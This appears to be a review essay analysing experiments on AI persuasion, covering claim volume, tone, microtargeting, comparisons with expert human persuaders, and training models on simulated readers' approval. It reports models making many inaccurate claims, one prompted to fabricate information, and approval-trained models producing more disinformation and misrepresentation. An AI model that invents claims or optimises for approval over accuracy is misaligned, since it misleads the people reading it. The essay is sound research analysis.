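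The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalization in one campaign. They used part of the data to identify the best combinations and the rest to measure their effect. The figures in the last two rows of this table are approximate because they are the average number of claims multiplied by the average shares.

| Per conversation | Average condition | Maximal persuasion |
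|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims | 0.90 | 6.75 |
| Accurate claims | 4.70 | 15.75 |

A person in one of the maximal-persuasion conversations read about 22 claims, 7 of them inaccurate. That was 7.5 times as many inaccurate claims as the average participant read, but also more than three times as many accurate ones, a difference of about 11. Calling such a person simply misinformed would therefore be misleading, although they would have had to work out for themselves which claims were wrong.

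The falsehoods might have caused the extra persuasion, or they might have been a by-product of making so many claims. Two results favor the by-product explanation. First, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points compared with the normal information prompt, but its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, which is within the range of chance. Second, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable positive association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

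The fabrication test was weak because its instruction added only 2.5 percentage points of falsehood, which hardly changed what participants read. The second result is more informative because it suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. If so, neither deliberate nor careless falsehoods would affect how persuasive a model is, and a developer who selects models for persuasiveness alone would have no reason to notice them.

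Persuasion and accuracy do not have to conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The share of accurate claims rose by almost 5 percentage points, and persuasiveness stayed about the same.

### Models against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on the volume of information, a model that writes faster should out-persuade even a very skilled human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy stances with a human or a model, without being told which. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt.

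| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's mind, and looked up what the AI would have said in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Every individual persuader's estimated effect was below the AI's average.

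The AI normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its effect fell by 4.2 points and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is better evidence than the correlation in the *Science* study, because the researchers controlled length and speed directly. Participants also rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned from it, but only 6 or 7 points lower for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to.

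Slowing the AI down also cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI.

The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation here either. The debaters' 54% increase was 1.6 claims, which implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. At the rate found in the *Science* study, its seven additional claims should have added about 2 points, which is more than the experiment's margin of error allows. Evidently each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, and the AI was more persuasive overall at full speed because it made about eight times as many.

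Confident wording did not explain the AI's advantage. In the quiz experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues had found that models sounded more convinced than their human rivals. In these political conversations, the AI hedged less than the humans did but also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for such wording did not reduce its advantage.

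Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate and accurate claims were equally associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. This supports the by-product explanation, and it also means that readers are unlikely to respond less favorably to a model that makes inaccurate claims.

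The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about another topic, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve, so this experiment again tested information, though of a more practical kind.

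Most of these effects faded. Between 5 and 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

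The setting suited the AI in some respects. Participants were paid to have a text conversation, usually for about 15 minutes. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. Speed was the AI's main advantage, so these rules may have widened the gap. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers could send more information than the debaters did. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so we cannot tell from the results how an AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

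### Changing the tone and keeping the argument

None of the experiments so far isolates tone. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, came closer by having models add emotion to an existing argument without changing its logic. They began with short fallacious arguments, such as that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. A model might add a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching ferrets "playfully dart around the room". In other versions, it replaced neutral words with loaded ones.

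Human checkers found that the models had made the argument more emotional in 94% of a sample and had kept the faulty reasoning in 89%. But in 74% of cases, the checkers perceived a different emotion from the one the researchers had asked for.

Other participants then read original and emotional versions, looked for fallacies and rated how convincing each argument was. Emotional framing reduced their accuracy at telling whether an argument was fallacious by 5.5% and their F1 score for naming the type of fallacy by 14.5%, both relative to their performance on the original arguments. The emotional versions were rated only slightly more convincing.

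Arguments seemed more convincing when readers felt fear, sadness or enjoyment, but the researchers could not assign those feelings at random. Someone who already likes ferrets may both enjoy the argument and agree with it. The added sentences also made some arguments longer, so even this experiment changed more than tone.

Tone can also affect whether people believe a chatbot that isn't trying to persuade them. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them wrong information in a more or less conversational tone. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State University news release, that people found the more conversational version more credible. They did so even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than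 chemotherapy for treating cancer. McVerry doesn't give the size of the effect, so it is hard to compare with the others.

Some participants could also click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer. Nearly half of them did, and they became more skeptical. The button may have caused only part of this change, because people who choose to check an answer may already doubt it. A small warning icon did not make participants more skeptical.

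A persuasive tone is less clearly effective when people have to make a decision and can weigh the evidence themselves. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive prose.

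People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. Making the explanation more persuasive didn't increase their reliance further, and the extreme version seemed to put some people off. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because the explanations made people more likely to follow the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong.

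The three kinds of explanation had similar lengths and reading levels, which rules out both as alternative causes. But Marusich and colleagues found exaggerated and manipulative language in the extreme version, and they don't regard it as differing only in persuasiveness. Their results are compatible with stronger arguments increasing reliance and obvious exaggeration reducing it.

### Whether facts beat emotion

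The *Science* study compared prompts that each changed many things at once, so its results don't by themselves show that facts persuade better than emotion. A model that follows a storytelling prompt will probably devote much of its text to a character and a plot, leaving less room for figures. If the story persuades fewer people, the cause could be the emotion, the lack of figures or the model's limited skill at storytelling.

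Suppose the council tests two letters about the bus lane. The calm one contains 15 checkable claims and raises support by 9 points, while the angry one contains 5 claims and raises it by 6. At 0.30 points per claim, the ten extra claims would account for the whole difference, and the angry tone would not have made the letter less persuasive. The council could check this by testing four letters of equal length, one for each combination of many or few claims and a calm or angry tone. Hackenburg and colleagues rightly conclude only that storytelling, deep canvassing and the rest were less effective as the models carried them out.

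More than a third of the claims that GPT-4o made under the information prompt were inaccurate, so "facts" is also the wrong word for them. The study supports the conclusion that checkable claims persuade people, whether or not they are true.

Even the advantage of the information prompt depends on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the same prompt with a plain instruction to persuade in two US experiments with 19,145 participants. The topics were a $15 minimum wage and lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. The experiments measured the change in the percentage of people who took the model's side.

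| Effect (percentage points) | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

Averaged over all the models, the information prompt was no better than the plain one. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT. The evidence that it hurt GPT is more convincing. In August, Claude and Grok each gained less than 1 point, and the standard error of every estimate was more than 1 point. Their gains in November were larger but even less certain. GPT's losses appeared in both experiments and were several times larger than the other two models' August gains.

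The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how prominently each of 4,790 conversations used ten strategies. Conversations with more sources, evidence and numbers did not change opinions more. Conversations with more calls to action, such as suggestions to phone a state representative, changed opinions considerably more. GPT-5 made many calls to action under the plain prompt. Conversations in which the model argued against what the participant had said changed opinions less.

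Causation may run the other way in these associations. A model is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the other person has been persuaded, and more likely to keep rebutting someone who resists. The result for sources and numbers is harder to explain this way, but it measures something different from information density, because a five-point rating can give the same top score to a conversation with 12 figures and one with 35. The result still suggests that the relationship between claims and persuasion weakens once a conversation contains a lot of evidence. The experiments with expert persuaders fit that idea. The AI at full speed made 25 more claims than the slowed version but gained only 4.2 points, whereas a constant 0.30 points per claim would have given 7.5.

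A further problem for "facts beat emotion" is that the *Science* study and the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le measured only opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models persuade 14,779 UK adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and then offered them a real petition to sign with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, they compared eight strategies. Information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions of the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it:

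| Strategy | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All the strategies combined | 23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Starting with small commitments and building up | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies, including one that aimed to arouse emotion, fell between the last two rows. Across all eight, how much a strategy changed opinions had no detectable correlation with how many signatures it produced. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the first experiment also found none across 15 combinations of model and prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mainly among people who already did. Existing supporters may be more likely to sign if they are given a reason to act now than if they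 are given another fact.

Emotion is not necessarily what makes people act. The emotional strategy was not among the three best at producing signatures, and even the information prompt produced most of the best strategy's gain. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a preregistered experiment with American parents, a model wrote personalized letters about climate change that appeared to come from the future. The letters aroused emotion but did not make parents more willing to take climate action. The researchers suggest that readers also need to find such a message credible and authentic, and recommend testing AI-written letters beforehand for anything that seems artificial or exaggerated.

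## Experiments on tailoring messages to an audience

A council that writes one letter for bus passengers and another for drivers assumes that the two groups respond differently to the same text. How much this tailoring can help depends on how different their responses are.

### The most that tailoring can gain

The largest possible gain comes from a simple subtraction:

gain from tailoring = average effect when each person gets the best message for them − average effect of the single best message for everyone

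Suppose half the residents are passengers and half are drivers, and the council has two letters about the bus lane.

| Increase in support (points) | Passengers | Drivers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A to everyone | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Letter B to everyone | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Each group's better letter | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With perfect sorting, tailoring raises the average effect by 1 point. If the council misclassifies a quarter of each group, the average effect is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.5, and the gain falls to 0.5. If it misclassifies half, the sorting is no better than chance and the gain is zero.

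Tailoring can raise support less than sending everyone the same letter when one group is much larger than the other. If 90% of residents are passengers, sending everyone letter A raises support by 4.8 points on average. Sorting residents with the same error rate still raises it by 4.5 points, which is 0.3 points less.

Tailoring also gains nothing unless different letters work best on different groups. If drivers respond less than others to both letters, the council should send everyone the stronger one. In political campaigns, using data about individuals or narrow groups to tailor messages to them is called microtargeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites a body of research in which political messages moved people of different demographic groups in broadly similar ways.

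A large 2023 evaluation by Tappin and colleagues found that microtargeting had an advantage, though only on some issues. Tappin's team tested messages on people beforehand and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best for each group. A language model given only a profile and an instruction to tailor has to guess which argument will suit the reader and write a new text around it. The guess may be wrong, and the new text may be weaker than a generic one, so experiments can find that tailoring by language models makes messages less persuasive as well as more.

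### Matching a message to personality

An early attempt to automate this kind of matching predates ChatGPT. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) extended a debating system to select arguments by their moral foundation. Three liberals and three conservatives, too few people to establish much, ranked the results and tended to find the morally framed arguments more effective when an argument challenged their own view.

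In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven studies with 1,788 people in total, using messages generated from short prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first study, 120 people saw ads written for opposite personality types side by side and marked which they found more effective. The more extraverted participants were, the more they favored the ad written for extraverts. The same was true of openness and conscientiousness, but not of agreeableness. In another study, people who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority preferred climate appeals based on that value. Across all seven studies, 20 of 33 such effects were statistically significant.

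Most of these comparisons had no generic message. In the council's example, the right letter beats the wrong one by 2 points, twice what tailoring gains over sending everyone the same letter. The result is also the same whether an introvert dislikes the extravert's advertisement or is persuaded by the introvert's. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

Only their last study included a generic advertisement. The researchers invited back people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier, and 297 took part. ChatGPT wrote each of them advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to their most pronounced trait. In ratings of the first version each participant saw, the tailored Rome advertisement scored 0.43 points higher than the generic one on a seven-point scale, and people who saw it said they would spend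 $117 more on the trip. For the sneakers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, both of which could be due to chance. When the researchers compared each person's ratings of both versions, the advantage for Rome shrank to 0.24 points and $58.

Matz and colleagues suggest that a trip offers more to personalize than a pair of shoes. The generic Rome advertisement mentioned Vatican City and luxury accommodation, while the version for extraverts promised nightlife until sunrise. This is emphasis framing by audience, since each version stressed different features of the trip. But the prompts for the two products also differed. The Rome prompt named the trait, for example a low score on conscientiousness, while the sneaker prompt described the same kind of person as "disorganized and careless", which may have led to less flattering advertisements.

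These amounts were also hypothetical. In a preregistered study, 320 people each saw only one version of a message. Matching the message to the person raised their ratings of it but had no detectable effect on how much they said they would pay or donate.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested political advertisements on UK adults in four studies, one with 440 participants and three with about 800 each. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten advertisements from 1 to 5 and answered questions about their openness to experience. The researchers measured mismatch as the distance between the person's openness and the openness that a language model predicted the advertisement would appeal to, both in standard deviations:

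mismatch = |person's openness − advertisement's openness|

With real Facebook advertisements, each additional unit of mismatch was associated with a rating 0.07 or 0.08 points lower. Those advertisements also differed in subject, which may explain some of the effect. To control for this, the later studies had a model write two versions of each advertisement, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it, and showed each participant one at random. The effect fell to 0.03 points with ChatGPT and to 0.01 with GPT-3, which was not quite significant.

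Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. The simulation counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, but a voter can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their vote. The comparison was again with mismatched messages rather than generic ones.

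Telling people about the tailoring seems to make little difference to these ratings. In one of the studies by Matz and colleagues, telling some of the 471 participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities did not detectably change the effect of matching. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found that pop-up warnings did not eliminate the persuasive advantage of microtargeted messages (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

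### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured changes in opinion instead of ratings. They had 900 Americans debate a person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers compared the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent:

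| Opponent | Odds relative to a human without data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% in the last row compares GPT-4 with data to a human without data, so it includes the effect of replacing the human. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites it as the gain from personalization, and as evidence of a "consensus" that personalization is decisive. Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the data. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. That difference had a P value of 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and was based on about 150 debates of each kind.

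It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the data. Its style was much the same with and without them, including in length, reading ease and analytical language. Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different points to raise. This choice would have mattered more than usual because they had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which left less room than a full-page letter for arguments that appeal to different readers.

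In three of the four conditions, participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, presumably because they had spent ten minutes defending it. Only GPT-4 with personal data prevented this. Its advantage may be smaller with people who are only reading or listening.

### Tests against a generic message

Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored political messages with generic ones among 8,587 Americans. Each person in the treatment groups read one message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 wrote during the survey. For the tailored messages, the researchers gave GPT-4 between one and nine facts about the reader, drawn from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. They prompted it to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the reader without mentioning those facts. Another group read messages tailored to the wrong attributes, and a control group read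 nothing.

| Effect on support (percentage points) | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| All four issues | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Across all four issues, the tailored messages were 1.37 points less persuasive than the generic ones, and on China sanctions and NATO they did significantly worse. The reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to 0.8 points for the overall difference, so a gain of 2 points from tailoring is implausible, but a gain of half a point is still possible.

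Giving GPT-4 more facts about the reader hardly helped. Each additional attribute added 0.13 points, which was within the range of chance, and no attribute was more useful than the others. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may appeal to nearly everyone, that GPT-4 may misrepresent what different groups believe, or that it may write for a stereotype that few members of the group fit.

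Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on the role of teachers' political views in schools. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position. To tailor its messages, it received a fuller profile of the participant, including income, marital status, religion, home city and ideology. All the methods together changed attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored and generic messages were about equally persuasive. The researchers estimate that they would probably have detected a difference of more than about 1.5 points.

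They also checked what tailoring had changed. When they mapped the full texts by similarity of meaning, the tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but when they mapped one-sentence summaries of the main arguments, the two kinds overlapped. GPT-4 had apparently made much the same case in different ways. The researchers wanted this because it kept argument quality constant, but it means their result is mostly about tailored presentation. If Salvi and colleagues are right that GPT-4's advantage came from choosing different points to make, the two findings are compatible.

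In a paper by Caffier and colleagues, charity appeals tailored to the reader's demographics raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. The researchers think the second study's messages fitted their readers better. Appeals tailored to the wrong demographics did worse than generic ones in both studies. A reader who can tell that an appeal was meant for someone else may find it less relevant than a generic one.

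### Partisan voices and appeals to values

A model can also tailor a message by imitating someone from the reader's own political party. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue as a partisan Democrat or Republican, using that party's language and beliefs without naming it. The 4,955 participants, about half from each party, read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. The researchers expected messages that matched the reader's party to be more persuasive, because people tend to trust those who resemble them and moral reframing had worked in earlier studies.

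On average, the matching voice did not make messages more persuasive. Compared with GPT-4 writing in no particular voice, it was 1.2 points more persuasive when arguing for these positions and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against them, and both differences could be due to chance. The matching voice was more persuasive than the opposing party's voice on two of the six positions, by 4.3 points for the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points against vaccine mandates.

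The imitation may have been too weak to test the idea. Participants correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues had forbidden overt party cues, which real influence campaigns often use and earlier research had found persuasive. Messages that GPT-4 wrote without any role were 2 to 3 points more persuasive than those by professional political consultants, a larger difference than the partisan voice made on average. However, the consultants were all Democrats, and GPT-4's advantage came from arguments for right-wing positions.

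Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, compared two ways of tailoring a correction. Before the 2024 election, 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election described a specific claim in their own words. An AI then fact-checked the claim in a conversation tailored either to information or to the person's values. Both kinds of conversation reduced confidence in the claim more than a conversation on another subject or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

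The result suggests that appealing to a person's values adds little once the model has responded to what the person believes. The experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring, because both kinds of conversation answered the participant's own claim. Someone who believes that a particular county's machines switched votes needs evidence about those machines, and a general defense of elections might not address their reason for doubt.

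### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues mostly asked how persuasive a message seemed, while the studies that found no gain asked people about the issue itself. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings of persuasiveness by citing a meta-analysis in which they had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, which means the ratings account for about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy, but did not consistently change their donations. Similarly, a shop owner may enjoy a letter that reflects shopkeepers' concerns without becoming more supportive of the bus lane. But Salvi and colleagues measured opinions and still found a gain, so the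 choice of measure can't explain all of the disagreement.

The comparison message matters at least as much. In Hackenburg and Margetts's results on NATO, the correctly tailored message was almost six times as persuasive as the wrongly tailored one, a significant difference, but a third less persuasive than the generic message. Without the generic message, the results would have looked like strong evidence for tailoring, and most of the personality studies did not include one. A systematic review of 702 experimental tests, cited by Simchon and colleagues, found an average correlation of 0.17 between message matching and persuasion. What that figure means for a campaign depends on how many of the tests used a neutral message for comparison.

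Researchers also disagree about which data a model needs. Teeny and Matz responded to Hackenburg and Margetts' results with a letter arguing that tailoring to simple demographics was bound to fail, while tailoring to detailed psychological traits might succeed. Hackenburg and Margetts answered in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this data but seldom know a voter's personality. Salvi and colleagues' results support the first point, since GPT-4 did better when given just six ordinary facts about a person.

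Both sides accept that GPT-4 may not have tailored its messages enough. Participants were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to say that a message would appeal to someone somewhat like them when it was correctly tailored than when it was generic. More data may not solve this. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a sentence for each trait instead of one message for the whole person.

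In a conversation, even a model with no profile of the reader can adapt to them. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, point out that each reply from the participant changes what the chatbot says next. If a driver mentions parking, the chatbot can respond to that, so knowing in advance that the person drives helps less. That may be why personal data added only 0.43 points in the large *Science* study, where people could talk with a model for up to ten turns. Salvi and colleagues' debates were also interactive, but GPT-4 had only three short turns to learn about its opponent. Almost all of these studies used paid survey participants, but a field trial on Reddit tested personalization among people who were already arguing with one another.

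The larger experiments tend to find smaller gains. With about 150 debates of each kind, Salvi and colleagues could detect only a big difference, so their estimate may well be too high. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain, with a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 28,000 people, divided equally between a tailored and a generic message. Meta-analysis has not resolved the question, since Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly used personalization. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports an advantage for replies adapted to their context, but these were replies to other people's posts, so the context included what someone had just said.

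The *Science* study deserves the most weight for conversations about politics because it was large and randomized and measured opinions. It estimated a small gain from tailoring. For single political messages, the best evidence fits either a gain of that size or none. Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or older models, and newer ones may be better at predicting which message will appeal to whom. Better predictions would bring the gain closer to its maximum, but raising the maximum would require messages that appeal much more to one group than to another. If the council's letters were worth 7 points to the right readers and 1 to the wrong ones, perfect sorting would gain 3 points instead of 1, but each misdirected letter would lose 6 points instead of 2.

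## Accuracy when models are trained for approval or told to stay truthful

Most of the experiments so far changed the instructions given to a finished model. A company can also retrain a model on its audience's reactions, so that it writes more of what people liked. Since people in the UK persuasion experiments barely noticed false claims, training on such reactions may do little to discourage a model from inventing things.

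### Training on readers' choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be accurate as well as appealing. In the social media task, for example, the models were told to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

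GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated all 20 readers from short character biographies, such as those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader saw two messages about the same source, commented on them and chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the message that most readers prefer becomes an example for the model to imitate, along with the notes the model made before writing it, and the researchers discard the other message. Let a be the source text, m₁ and m₂ the two messages, m* the winner, and π(m | a) the probability that the model writes m when given a. Training adjusts the model to minimize

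choice loss = −average of log π(m* | a)

The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the winning message.

The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the readers' comments. If tᵢ is the comment by reader i, the model minimizes

feedback loss = choice loss − λ × average of Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

where Σ adds up the 20 readers and λ is the weight on their comments, which El and Zou set to 1. A choice reveals only which pitch won, whereas a comment might reveal that the reader liked the color options and found the opening dull.

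Neither formula has a term for accuracy. If a pitch with an invented feature wins, training makes the model more likely to write pitches like it.

Training usually made the messages more popular. With text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of contests against those of the untrained model, and Llama's campaign statements won 54.9%, where 50% would mean no improvement. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, at 50.5%. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for several kinds of unwanted content:

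| Share of messages flagged, before and after text feedback | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

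### What the headline figures mean

The largest figure in the paper's abstract, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Even after this increase, more than 95% of the posts passed the check. Llama's rate fell but remained higher than Qwen's. Averaged over both models and both training methods, the rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%. El and Zou report an average increase of 71.1% because they average the relative changes, which gives the most weight to the model that started with the lowest rate.

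The abstract also pairs results from different training runs. It puts a 6.3% gain in sales, from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning, next to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama trained with text feedback. It also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. In absolute terms, the 14.0% rise is about three extra deceptive pitches out of 1,024.

Differences that small can easily be due to chance. El and Zou repeated the study with readers defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The writing instructions didn't mention the audience, so the models should have scored about the same in both studies before training. Yet Qwen's rate of social media disinformation before training was 1.66% in one study and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%.

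Qwen's increase with text feedback looks real despite this variation, since it ended at 4.79% in both studies. Populist language and misrepresentation in sales changed most consistently, increasing in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience. With the second audience, however, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged a message if it contained any number absent from the source. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, and a model trained with text feedback wrote that it had killed 80. The check would not catch an invented quotation, a missing caveat or a true figure used misleadingly. It can also penalize specific writing. The untrained model's post about Quetta gave no figures, so it could not be flagged.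 If training led Qwen to use more numbers, more of its posts would contain a wrong one even if its error rate per number stayed the same.

GPT-4o's check for disinformation also makes mistakes. The researchers reviewed ten social media posts it had flagged and ten it had passed, and disagreed with it about one in each group. Ten posts are too few to estimate an error rate, but if GPT-4o wrongly passed even 3% of all posts, it would have missed more cases in Qwen's original posts than it caught.

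### Simulated readers and real ones

El and Zou also tested whether people's preferences matched those of the simulated shoppers. They showed paid participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by Llama after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated shoppers.

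This suggests that the trained model had learned something about human taste, at least for one model and one task. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging the same 49 pairs, so the result is less certain than the reported P value of 0.00016 implies. Participants said only which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so their answers don't show whether they would have minded an invented feature.

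A simulated audience faces no consequences from its choices. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material that the product description didn't mention. A real customer who received a hard plastic case might return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and can penalize fabrication, which might reduce the problem. A model acting as the reader may also favor writing that resembles its own. However, shoppers may increasingly leave purchases to AI assistants, and a seller's model would then be writing for readers much like the simulated shoppers.

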